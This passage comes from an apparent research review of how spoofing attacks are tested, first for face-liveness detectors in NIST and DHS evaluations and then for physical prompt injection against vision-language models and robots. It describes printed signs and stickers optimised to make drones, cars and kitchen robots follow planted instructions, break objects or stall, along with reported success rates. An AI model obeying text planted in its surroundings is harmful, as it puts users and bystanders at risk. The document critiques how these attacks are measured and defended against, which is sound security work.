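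All 82 algorithms were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 were also designed to detect evasion, NIST's word for what a concealer does. NIST used five of the attack types to test impersonation detection and all nine to test evasion detection.

NIST originally planned not to describe any of the nine attack types, because it wanted to encourage detectors that work against unknown attacks and discourage developers from tuning their algorithms to particular ones. Ngan and colleagues also note that attackers do not advertise their methods. After seeing the results, NIST named only the three types that several developers could already detect well: photographs shown on paper or a tablet, flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head, and ordinary protective face masks. It published error rates for the other six but identified them only by number.

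Naming a type that most detectors miss would tell attackers which method to choose, while naming one that many detectors catch gives away little. The recipes themselves are not secret, since public documents describe all nine types. Following its rule, NIST left Type 5 unnamed because only one developer did well against it. That developer's best algorithm missed none of the attacks, but the next best developer's algorithm missed 34%.

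Under the policy, a buyer who learns that products miss most Type 4 attacks cannot tell whether a beginner could carry one out or only an expert, and so cannot judge how much the result matters.

### Two ways to set the threshold

NIST compared the algorithms in two ways. For the convenience measure, it set each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm flagged 1% of honest images as attacks, then measured the share of attacks it missed (the APCER). This suits an automated border gate, where nearly everyone is honest and each false alarm takes up an officer's time. For the security measure, NIST set the threshold so that the algorithm missed 1% of attacks of a given type, then measured the share of honest images it flagged (the BPCER). This suits access to a bank account, where a missed attack is expensive.

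The table gives the best results for each type. In each cell, the first number is the share of attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are flagged, and the second is the share of genuine images flagged when 1% of attacks are missed. The two numbers often come from different algorithms.

| Attack type | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, undisclosed | 7% / 6.9% | 13% / 15.1% |
| 2, undisclosed | Not tested | 12% / 3.5% |
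| 3, silicone mask | 0% / 0.03% | 5% / 1.4% |
| 4, undisclosed | 13% / 20.0% | 62% / 19.1% |
| 5, undisclosed | Not tested | 0% / 0.05% |
| 6, protective mask | Not tested | 0% / 0.0% |
| 7, undisclosed | 1.2% / 1.2% | 14% / 3.5% |
| 8, photograph | 0% / 0.01% | 0.9% / 0.6% |
| 8, photograph, zoomed | 0.5% / 0.6% | 6% / 5.2% |
| 9, undisclosed | Not tested | 5.2% / 2.8% |

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. For Type 4 attacks in evasion, the algorithm kasikornlabs-000 tied for best on convenience, missing 62% of attacks. To cut its misses to 1%, it had to flag 45% of honest images, while aware-001 had to flag only 19%. But aware-001 was not among the ten best on convenience, and the lowest-ranked algorithms on that list missed 90% of attacks.

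The table also overstates how well a single product would perform, because a buyer cannot choose a different algorithm for each type of attack. The algorithm idrnd-001 is among the ten best on convenience for every type in the impersonation test. It missed no ordinary photo attacks and 2% of silicone masks, but it missed 42% of both Type 4 and Type 7 attacks. Its result under the biometric standard's worst-species rule would therefore be 42%. A buyer could combine several products. When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation type and most evasion types, which suggests that the algorithms make different mistakes.

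Results also depended on whether an algorithm was checking for impersonation or evasion. The algorithm cyberlink-002 missed 1% of silicone masks when checking for impersonation and 60% of the same type when checking for evasion, with a false alarm rate of 1% both times. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers aimed the two functions at different attacks. Protective masks are an unusual case because most people who wear one aren't trying to deceive anybody, and detecting this "attack" only means detecting the mask.

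NIST used bootstrapping to estimate a margin of error for each miss rate. The margin is four percentage points for the 62% result. It is zero for the algorithm that missed none of the 207 silicone mask images, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on that algorithm's miss rate, or more if several images show the same mask.

Video helped many algorithms, though by very different amounts. On one set of recordings, kasikornlabs-000 had to flag 19% of genuine still images to keep missed attacks at 1%, but only 2% of genuine videos from the same sessions. That comparison used just 79 attack videos, so a 1% limit allows no misses, and one difficult attack video can greatly change the share of genuine videos flagged.

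All the algorithms date from early 2023, and newer detectors may do better.

### Photographs without edges

In the ordinary photo attacks, the images usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. NIST also tested a zoomed version in which neither was visible. Each set has 1,417 images, which suggests that the zoomed images are the ordinary ones with the surroundings cropped out. The table shows how the share of missed attacks changed for some of the better algorithms, with false alarms at 1%.

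| Algorithm | Task | Edges and hands usually visible | Zoomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| idrnd-001 | Impersonation | 0% | 0.5% |
| idemia-011 | Impersonation | 0% | 2.8% |
| iproov-001 | Impersonation | 0.3% | 4% |
| kakao-000 | Evasion | 0.9% | 7% |
| kakao-001 | Evasion | 1.8% | 12% |
| aware-002 | Evasion | 8% | 31% |

Ngan and colleagues state that errors rose for all algorithms when the photos were zoomed, but their tables show one exception. In the evasion test, facedirect-002 missed 47% of the ordinary photo attacks and 30% of the zoomed ones. The general pattern is still strong. For example, in the impersonation test, alice-001 missed none of the ordinary photo attacks but was not among the ten best algorithms on the zoomed ones, where the tenth-best missed about 6%.

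A detector that relied only on the texture of paper or the glow of a screen would find the same evidence in both versions. Many algorithms had probably learned to rely partly on a rectangular edge or a pair of hands. Zooming could also have hurt their performance in other ways, such as by removing background that they needed to judge the size of the face, and the test does not separate these causes.

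Unlike the silences in the ASVspoof data, the edge of a tablet is real evidence of an attack, but the attacker controls whether it appears in the picture. If the test had used only the ordinary pictures, four algorithms would have scored perfectly on photo attacks, and the results would not have shown how much they depended on the attacker's framing.

### Homeland Security's demonstration and rally

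The Department of Homeland Security tested active detectors, which require an action from the user, such as turning their head, and passive ones, which only analyse an image or video. It accepted six active and 15 passive systems for the 2024 demonstration. About 660 volunteers took part, and testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

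The department set benchmarks for several measures. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* gives the following results for honest users.

| Measure | Benchmark | Active systems that met it | Passive systems that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest presentations flagged (BPCER) | Below 3% | 0 of 6 | 9 of 15 |
| Average time, active | Under 30 seconds | 2 of 6 on both phones | Not applicable |
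| Average time, passive | Under 5 seconds | Not applicable | 11 of 15 |
| Satisfied users | Over 90% | 1 of 6 on both phones | Not applicable |

No active system met every benchmark. The active systems wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 58.6% of honest presentations, and the error rate was 20% for people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% for younger adults. Someone who fails such a check may be unable to open an account.

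The systems did better against attacks. The department's benchmark was an APCER below 3% for each of three classes of attack, from the simplest (A) to the most sophisticated (C). Of the 12 combinations of six active systems and two kinds of phone, ten met the benchmark for class A and six met it for classes B and C. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of attacks that used screens and printouts, but the median miss rate for those attacks was 2%.

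For the 2025 rally, the department set a demanding goal and an easier threshold for each measure. It tested six active and 12 passive systems, and the results came out in 2026. No system met every goal. Only one active system (A5) and one passive system (P9) met every threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The table compares these two with A2, an active system that narrowly missed.

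| System | Honest presentations flagged | Attacks missed | Satisfied users | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5, active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 93% | 23 seconds |
| P9, passive | Below 0.5% | 1.7% | Not measured | 2.3 seconds |
| A2, active | 6% | 0% | 96% | 18 seconds |

A2 met three of the four goals, and none of the other 17 systems met more than one, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. A2 fell short only because it flagged 6% of honest presentations, above the 5% threshold. A bank worried about fraud might still prefer A2 to A5, which passed but let through one attack in 30.

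The other passive systems mostly failed on security. Eight of the 12 met the threshold for honest users, but only P9 met the threshold for missed attacks.

The numbers of systems that passed in the two years are not comparable. The limit for flagged honest presentations rose from 3% to 5%, and the limit for missed attacks must also have risen, because A5 passed despite missing 3.3% of attacks. If the department calculated its rates the same way both times, A5 would have failed both 2024 benchmarks, and P9 would have passed.

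The agencies also keep different things secret. NIST names the developers but hides most of the attacks, while Homeland Security keeps individual companies' results anonymous, as Federal News Network reported when the programme began. Companies may identify themselves afterwards, and those with good results have more reason to do so. A buyer who sees only the named results will therefore probably overestimate how well the products on the market perform.

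### Stored images and live trials

In the 2024 demonstration, the median passive system made no errors with honest users, while the median active system rejected 15% of them. This gap may overstate how much more convenient passive detection is, because the department tested the two kinds differently. Volunteers used the active systems live, while the passive systems processed stored images that staff had helped to take in good light.

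A later experiment shows how much such help can matter. For *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026), Howard, Plesh and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detectors. Everyone took selfies without help from staff, using an app that captured the picture automatically. About half also had pictures taken with staff guidance, in office light and in near darkness. The vendors had set their detectors to flag 1% of honest users. A detector met the benchmark if it flagged fewer than 3% of them on the phone where it performed worst.

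| Conditions | Average BPCER | Median BPCER | Detectors that met the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guidance | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Office-level light, automatic capture | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, staff guidance | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

To separate the effect of the conditions from differences between products and phones, Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the error counts:

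log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.27 + product + phone + conditions

Here p is the probability that a detector flags an honest user, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of that error. The last term is 0 for office light, 0.70 for automatic capture and 1.40 for low light. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding 0.70 doubles the odds and adding 1.40 multiplies them by about four. A typical product that flags 1.4% of honest users in office light would flag 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

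Some products were far more sensitive than that. One detector flagged no users in office light on any phone, but in low light it flagged 66% of users on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. The figure for automatic capture is harder to interpret because the light was also warmer and came more from the front, and the app cropped faces differently on the iPhone. The absence of staff may therefore account for only part of the increase.

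These results also limit what a buyer can conclude from NIST's figures. NIST chose each threshold after it had the scores, so a false alarm rate of 1% on its images may not hold for others. The vendors in the newer experiment had to aim for 1% in advance, and their false alarm rates on their worst phones ranged from 0% to 44% even in office light. Howard and colleagues warn that a company whose customers keep failing in dim rooms may loosen the threshold, which would let through more attacks in good light as well. Their experiment included only honest users, so it does not show whether darkness also helps hide a fake.

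With stored images, as in the competitions, every product faces the same test, and adding another product takes little work. This let NIST compare ordinary and zoomed photographs on 82 algorithms. NIST also had more than 1,000 images for most of its attack types, a number that live tests can rarely reach. For example, if testers had divided 1,200 attacks evenly among the 12 combinations of active system and phone in the 2024 demonstration, each combination would have faced about 100, or 33 per class. Even if a system stopped all 33 and every attack were independent, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 9%.

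Live trials include the effects of the phone's camera, the app's instructions and the user's confusion, and they show how long the process takes. They are also the only way to test a detector that asks the user to respond. The newer experiment was a compromise that captured fresh images under realistic conditions and then ran the same images through all nine products. That works for passive detectors, which don't affect the images they receive, but it would not work for active detectors or for a robot whose movements change what its camera sees next.

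## How are physical attacks on multimodal models tested today?

Researchers who devise a physical attack on a multimodal model usually test it themselves. They choose the model and the task, make the signs or sounds, and decide what counts as success. The main result is normally an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 cover written instructions, misleading labels, interference with sensors, and text that slows a model down.

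None of the seven studies tested a model released in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and early Gemini models used in these studies, so every figure below for those companies' models is for an older version.

### Signs that give orders

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on three kinds of agent. A drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing, a driving agent had to choose a manoeuvre, and a tracking drone had to find a police car. Each agent used one of two models from 2024, GPT-4o or the smaller, open InternVL2.5 8B.

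The team searched for effective signs in two steps. A language model first proposed short texts, saw how the target responded and proposed others, until it had a list of up to ten. An optimiser then looked for the combination of text and colours, π, that worked on as many training images as possible:

maximise Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Here g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, f is the model, p is its instruction and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The term in brackets is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the same sum divided by the number of images, so the optimiser directly tried to raise the rate on the training images. Results on images held back from the search are more informative.

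| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

The columns without a sign are the baseline for the others. On the driving task, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's preferred answer a third of the time even without an attack, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o drove better but was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text.

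Attacks can overfit, just as detectors can. When the team tailored a separate sign to each landing scene, the success rate on those scenes rose from 73% to 84%. On new scenes, the tailored signs succeeded only 48% of the time, compared with 71% for the general-purpose sign.

To test with real objects, the team printed its signs and placed them on or near a small robotic vehicle that blocked another's path. The correct output was an instruction for the second vehicle to stop. GPT-4o's output was an instruction to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the blocking vehicle and 93% with the sign beside it, up from 4% with no sign. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54% and 42%, up from 17%. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that the vehicle might collide with something, followed by the sign as a reason to proceed.

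Burbano and colleagues do not state how many photographs they used to calculate these percentages. For the comparison without an attack, they removed the objects that carried the signs instead of leaving a blank or harmless sign in place, so some of the difference could come from the presence of a new object. The simulations suggest that wording matters more than the object's presence. On the landing task, GPT-4o followed a poorly chosen text only 6% of the time, even in optimised colours.

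In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who cannot experiment on the target and does not know what its user will ask. They had a language model write candidate texts and used a second model to find the ones that a camera-based system would read most reliably. They tested the attack on ten models from 2023 and 2024, which answered questions, planned and navigated in two simulators, one of a city and one of building interiors. The attack's success rate ranged from 16% to 98%, and was at least 70% in 47 of the 60 combinations of model, simulator and task. When they tested six models in navigation on a real ground vehicle, the rate was between 80% and 98%.

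The language of a sign can affect how often an attack succeeds. When Ling and colleagues wrote the instructions in Chinese, French or Spanish instead of English, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 98% to between 19% and 24%. Against GPT-4o it fell only from 95% to 87% or 88%. A tester who treated all four languages as one species would get an average that describes neither model well.

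### What counts as success

Almost every study defines "attack success rate" differently. Burbano and colleagues require the model to choose the action the attacker wanted. Ling and colleagues count a success whenever the model's output contains a target word from the sign, so a model that quoted the sign in order to reject it would count as fooled. If the target word were an ordinary command such as "stop", a cautious vehicle might also produce it without any attack. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

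*VLA-RISK*, a benchmark submitted anonymously to the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, uses two opposite definitions of attack success. Its visual attacks add misleading words to what a robot or car sees, and they succeed if the system no longer completes its task. OpenVLA, an open robot model from 2024, completed 72.5% of one set of tasks without an attack and 31% when objects carried false labels. The benchmark divides the drop by the original rate, (72.5 − 31)/72.5, to get an attack success rate of 57%. An attack that makes a robot drop a cup therefore counts as a success, even if the label was meant to make the robot pick up something else.

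The benchmark's other attacks replace the user's instruction with an impossible one, and they count as successful if the robot completes the task anyway. OpenVLA completed 82% of one set of tasks with the original instructions and 71% with the impossible ones, so the attack success rate is 71/82, or 87%. The paper concludes that instruction attacks are more damaging than visual attacks because their average success rate is 64%, compared with 39%. But the 64% measures how often the robot completes the task despite the impossible instruction, while the 39% measures how often it fails, so comparing them means little.

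It can also be unclear how many cases a success rate is based on. The benchmark lists 20 driving scenarios for each kind of attack, but its six driving success rates, which range from 22.2% to 66.7%, are all multiples of one ninth. This suggests that they are based on nine cases, or a multiple of nine.

The attack success rate also depends on which trials are counted. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that must find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere. They placed a sticker with a misleading label in each scene. Without a sticker, the robot completed the whole task in only ten of 1,199 episodes, and failed only at the final step in another 49. The researchers discarded the other 1,140 because the robot would probably have failed in those with or without the sticker. In 40 of the remaining 59 episodes (68%), the robot picked up the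 wrong thing, usually the sticker itself but in three cases a knife.

Iranmanesh and Liu call 68% an exact figure because they used every suitable episode. But the 59 episodes are only a sample for predicting results in other homes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 78%. The result also depends on a change they made to the robot. Its standard object detector does not respond to text, so they added CLIP, an image model that once mistook an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod, and let it override the detector. They argue that this design resembles newer robots, but the standard robot would probably have ignored the stickers.

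### Do simulated attacks predict real ones?

Most trials in these studies are digital, because adding a sign to an image by computer takes much less work than printing and photographing one. Three of the studies allow some check on whether the results hold for real objects.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison, which concerns handwritten labels. It uses 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note bearing an unrelated word. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, and the notes carry 206 different words. The team then digitally made two more versions of each photograph, one with the note blank and one with the same word in a standard typeface. Because the note stays in the picture when the word is removed, the comparison isolates the effect of the writing.

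The team tested 99 CLIP-type models, which match images to captions, and 12 larger models that can answer questions. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The CLIP-type models lost an average of 26 percentage points of accuracy with handwritten labels and 36 with synthetic ones. The larger models lost about 27 points with handwritten labels and 24 with synthetic ones, but results varied widely among them.

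| Model | Blank note | Handwritten label | Synthetic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are a reliable substitute for real handwritten ones. Their results for the larger models suggest that synthetic labels are adequate for estimating an average over hundreds of objects, but much less so for deciding whether one particular label would work. On average, handwritten labels fooled a larger model on 325 of the 1,162 images and synthetic labels on 297, but only 201 images were in both groups. The synthetic label therefore failed on 38% of the images where the handwritten one worked, and the two versions gave different outcomes on 19% of all images. Some of this disagreement may be chance,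 since such models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

Handwritten labels lowered GPT-4o's score by less than three points, yet printed instructions misdirected it in about nine out of ten trials on both real vehicles. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model's resistance to misleading labels is a poor guide to its resistance to written instructions.

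The gap between simulation and reality is larger for viewing angle. Ling and colleagues turned their signs away from the camera in the two simulators and in front of the real vehicle. The table shows their average results for the six models they tested in all three settings.

| Angle | City simulator | Indoor simulator | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 45° | 56% | 73% | 71% |
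| 60° | 41% | 54% | 15% |

The paper describes the attack as highly robust to viewpoint in the real world. That is fair up to 45°, but at 60° the simulators greatly overstate the attack's real-world success. The simulated and real tests also differ in their tasks and surroundings, so the angle may not explain the whole gap. Distance also weakened the attack on the vehicle, where the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five. Ten volunteers also rated the text as less legible at five metres.

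For attacks on sensors, simulation erred in the other direction. *Phantom Menace*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, studied eight ways of interfering with the cameras and microphones of robots that run vision-language-action models. The team simulated each attack's effect, using recordings from real sensors or published descriptions, and then attacked a real robot arm. The table shows how often two of the four models still completed their tasks. The simulator figures are averages over four sets of tasks, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting.

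| Attack | π0, simulator | π0, real arm | π0-fast, simulator | π0-fast, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 | 86% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected light | 91% | 1 of 10 | 84% | 0 of 10 |
| Truncated image | 76% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 61% | 1 of 10 | 68% | 0 of 10 |
| Jammed microphone | 18% | 0 of 10 | 38% | 3 of 10 |
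| Injected voice command | 78% | 9 of 10 | 86% | 9 of 10 |

The simulated and physical results agree fairly well on sound but not on the camera attacks, although Lu and colleagues report strong alignment between them. Projected light barely affected either model in the simulator, but it stopped nearly every run on the real arm. Ten runs are few, but ten failures in a row would be next to impossible if π0-fast really had an 84% chance of completing its task. The real arm performed a different task, and retraining the models for it on one hour of demonstrations may have made them more fragile.

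Ten runs are too few to detect small effects. On the real arm, OpenVLA completed five of ten tasks without an attack and three of ten with an injected voice command, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, completed eight of ten without an attack and none with the same command. Lu and colleagues think an extra component that makes this version follow instructions more closely also made it follow the injected command.

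### Delay as the goal

An attacker may succeed just by delaying a model's answer, even if the answer is correct. Models generate text piece by piece, so response time rises roughly in proportion to the length of the output, including any written reasoning. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for readable text that makes a model reason at length about a simple driving decision.

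They added four such texts digitally to 3,000 road images and measured how long three open models from 2025 took to respond. All four texts slowed every model, raising response times to 1.15 to 2.24 times normal for Kimi-VL, 1.81 to 3.11 for Qwen3-VL and 2.25 to 6.96 for Gemma 3. Random text, used as a control, left response times almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times normal. The delay therefore came from the content of the texts, not the mere presence of writing.

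The measured slowdown depends on how it is calculated. On a subset of 100 images, the researchers divided Gemma 3's mean response time with one of the texts by its mean without it, and got a slowdown of 16.75 times. That is more than twice the highest figure from the full test, which included the same text. A few very slow responses can raise a mean substantially. For a robot, the absolute delay matters more than the ratio. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to respond with random text in view and 47.7 seconds with the attack. Even 8.2 seconds would be too long for an urgent driving decision.

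The digital test comprised 216,000 runs. For the physical test, Han and colleagues printed one sign, placed it in one office scene and repeated each measurement three times. The attack slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.74 and the other models by a factor of about two. This shows that the attack can work through a real camera, but one sign in one room is little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

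### From single images to complete systems

A robot or car sees a sign many times as it approaches, and most products do not act on a single image. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects published attacks by testing them against sign recognition systems in cars sold to the public. These systems are dedicated recognisers, not general multimodal models. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not generalise, and overall success was much lower than laboratory results suggested.

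A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must then fool the camera during the whole approach, because one correct reading defeats the attack. A single misreading may be enough for an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. The same success rate per image can therefore give the two attackers, who correspond roughly to the concealer and the impostor in biometrics, very different chances of success.

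The simulated household robot shows how memory can help an attacker. It stores each object's label in a three-dimensional map and does not check it again before picking the object up. In several episodes, the robot misread the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds, and then came back for it because of the stored label.

Most studies that test signs score each decision separately. The real-vehicle figures in *CHAI* are based on the model's answers to individual photographs, but *CHAI* also simulated complete drone flights. In those, a sign diverted the drone to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs, whereas without the sign it always chose the safe one. *VLA-RISK* tests whole robot tasks. It finds that when misleading text was in view but the robot still succeeded, OpenVLA needed about 21 more steps on average, a harm that a success rate alone would miss.

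### Defences and their cost

Two of the seven studies set out to test defences. Ling and colleagues either told the model to ignore text in its surroundings or masked text in the image before the model processed it. Each defence had a strict version that applied to all text and a looser version that applied only to suspicious text. All four versions reduced the attack success rate, and strict masking reduced it most. But masking all text also prevents a robot from reading shop names and warning notices. The team describes this trade-off but did not measure how much worse the defended models became at ordinary tasks.

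Lu and colleagues retrained the four robot models on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and found that this reduced performance on clean images by about 3% on average. On long tasks, π0's success rate without an attack fell from 85% to 77%, while for several other combinations of model and task it hardly changed. The improvement under attack varied even more. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 0% to 67% under moderate ultrasound blur, but only from 0.6% to 3.4% with truncated images.

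This evaluation used the same six kinds of camera attack that the team had used for retraining. Spoofing competitions would call all six known attacks, so the retrained models may do worse against unfamiliar ones. The team also tested the retrained models only against simulated attacks, whose results had poorly predicted those on the real arm.

Other work on defences was more limited. Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the image-processing part of one model with a version that had resisted labels better on its own. The combined model showed no clear gain in resistance, and its overall performance fell. Burbano and colleagues only discuss defences. They point out that a self-driving car must obey a road worker's handheld sign, so its model has to distinguish appropriate instructions from inappropriate ones rather than ignore them all.

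### Current practice compared

The table summarises the seven studies of multimodal models. For *VLA-RISK*, it includes only the visual attacks, since the others alter the user's own instruction. Years show when the models were released.

| Study | Real or simulated | Distinct instruments | Trials | Models | Rate without attack | Attacker's effort | Defence and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
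| Burbano and colleagues | Both: three digital tasks, one vehicle set-up | Total not stated | Over 100 digital images; physical number not stated | GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 (2024) | Yes, with sign and its support removed | Knowledge and access | Discussed only |
| Ling and colleagues | Both: two simulators, three real settings | 100 candidate texts; four kinds of carrier on the vehicle | Physical number not stated | Ten, six of them on the vehicle (2023–24) | No | Knowledge and access | Four tested; cost not measured |
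| Westerhoff and colleagues | Both: photographs taken in many places | 1,162 notes with 206 words | 1,162 images per version | 99 CLIP-type and 12 larger (2021–25) | Yes, with blank note | Not stated | One component replaced; no clear gain |
| Iranmanesh and Liu | Simulated homes | One sticker per episode | 59 episodes | CLIP (2021) in a modified robot | Yes, used to select episodes | Printer and brief access | Three proposed, none tested |
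| Lu and colleagues | Both: one simulator, one robot arm | Eight attack types | Ten real runs per model and attack | Four robot models (2024–25) | Yes | Knowledge and equipment | Retraining; about 3% |
| *VLA-RISK* | Digital text on simulated and stored scenes | 148 scenarios | 2,192 episodes | OpenVLA, π0, OpenEMMA (2024–25) | Yes | Not stated | None tested |
| Han and colleagues | Both: 3,000 road images, one office | Four texts; one printed sign | 216,000 digital runs; three physical repeats | Kimi-VL, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 (2025) | Yes, plus random text | Knowledge and number of model runs | Filtering suggested |

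The studies are weakest on physical trials. Two of the studies with real vehicles do not report the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. Of the other two tests on real robots, one used ten runs and the other used three repeats. Westerhoff and colleagues used by far the most real instruments, and the only ones that came from a stated number of people, but the models they tested only named objects in photographs. None of the studies combines many independently made instruments with a real robot that acts on what it sees.

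The tests also include little legitimate text. Six of the seven studies report performance without the attack, but usually in a scene with no sign at all. The exceptions use blank notes or random text, which resemble neither a real road sign nor a genuine instruction from a bystander. The two studies that tested defences did not measure how often a defended model ignores a sign it should obey. That rate would be the closest equivalent of the BPCER.

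Most of the papers describe what the attacker knows and can access, and some list equipment or the number of model runs. None gives its attacks a graded score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment they require. The papers report that one sign worked 93% of the time and another 54%, but not how long the first took to develop.

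## Which error measures should carry over?

Most biometric error rates can carry over to multimodal models, but evaluators must first redefine what counts as a successful attack and as honest use. AI security papers define attack success in incompatible ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that this leaves many claims about which AI system is safer, or which attack is stronger, unsupported. Their main example is jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules), but physical attacks raise the same problem.

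The table gives a counterpart for each of the main biometric measures.

| Biometric measure | Counterpart | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| IAPAR | Hijack rate | Share of trials with one attack family in which the system carries out the attacker's intended action |
| Highest rate of any species | Worst-family rate | Highest hijack rate among the families tested |
| False reject rate | Missed-request rate | Share of legitimate signs, labels or spoken requests that the system wrongly ignores |
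| RIAPAR | Sum of errors | Worst-family rate plus missed-request rate, at the same settings |
| Rates at each level of evaluation | Stage rates | Shares of trials in which the system reads the text, adopts it in its plan and acts on it |
| Non-response rate | Halt rate | Share of trials in which the system stops or misses a time limit, reported separately for attacks and honest scenes |

These rates describe the complete system. If a product has a separate filter that classifies text as hostile or harmless, an evaluator can also report APCER and BPCER for the filter, with almost no change to how they are defined.

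### Counting only the intended action

IAPAR counts acceptance as success because that is what an impostor at a fingerprint reader wants. An attacker who puts up a sign could want the system to do almost anything, so the evaluator must specify the intended action before the test and count a trial as a hijack only if the system carries it out. Reading the sign aloud or mentioning it in a plan does not count.

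In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated a kitchen robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. They inserted hostile text into either its instructions or its list of observations, and sorted 80 runs into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Attacker's goal | User's task | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | Achieved | Failed | 44 (55%) |
| Both completed | Achieved | Completed | 10 (12.5%) |
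| Injection resisted | Failed | Completed | 6 (7.5%) |
| Denial of service | Failed | Failed | 20 (25%) |

The attacker achieved their goal in 54 of 80 runs, or 67.5%. A tester who counted every failed task as a successful attack would report 64 runs, or 80%. That count would include 20 runs in which the attacker did not get the intended action, and it would miss ten successful attacks in which the robot still completed its task. The attack may not have caused some of those 20 failures, since the robot also failed three of ten runs without an attack.

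Counting failed tasks can even give a negative rate. In another task, the robot had to slice four foods, including an egg. Without an attack, it succeeded in two of ten runs. When its observations included a false notice with instructions to break a mug and the egg, it completed 80% of the attacker's actions but also finished slicing in four of five runs. The notice had drawn its attention to the egg earlier, and the simulator allows a robot to slice a broken egg. Under *VLA-RISK*'s formula for visual attacks, the attack success rate would be (20 − 80)/20, or −300%.

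Testers also need a rule for partial success. One of the attacker's goals in the 80 runs was to put a knife in a microwave and close the door, which takes four steps. The robot completed an average of 30% of the steps, yet Nagaraja and colleagues count the goal as achieved in 19 of 30 runs, or 63%. Both figures can be right only if some incomplete runs counted as successes. That may be reasonable for the other goal, breaking two objects, because one broken mug is already a loss. But picking up a knife is harmless, so a tester should specify which final state counts as success.

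The tester also needs to check that state independently. In this experiment, a separate program read it from the simulator, because the robot's language model could wrongly report a task as finished. With several robots, the check must cover all of them. When the team inserted hostile text into only one robot's observations, a second robot that shared its planning software carried out hostile actions in all five runs.

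### Results at each stage

A model may adopt the attacker's goal without being able to carry it out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured adoption and execution separately in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*. They gave simulated robots false descriptions of their surroundings, such as an object's properties or location, and recorded whether the plan matched the attacker's goal and whether the final state did. They used only tasks that the robot could complete without an attack. The table shows averages over three simulators.

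| Model | Plan adopted the goal | Robot achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |

GPT-5.6-luna looks the most resistant if the tester examines only plans, but the three models are almost equally resistant once the robot acts. The main result should therefore be the hijack rate, with the stage rates alongside to explain it.

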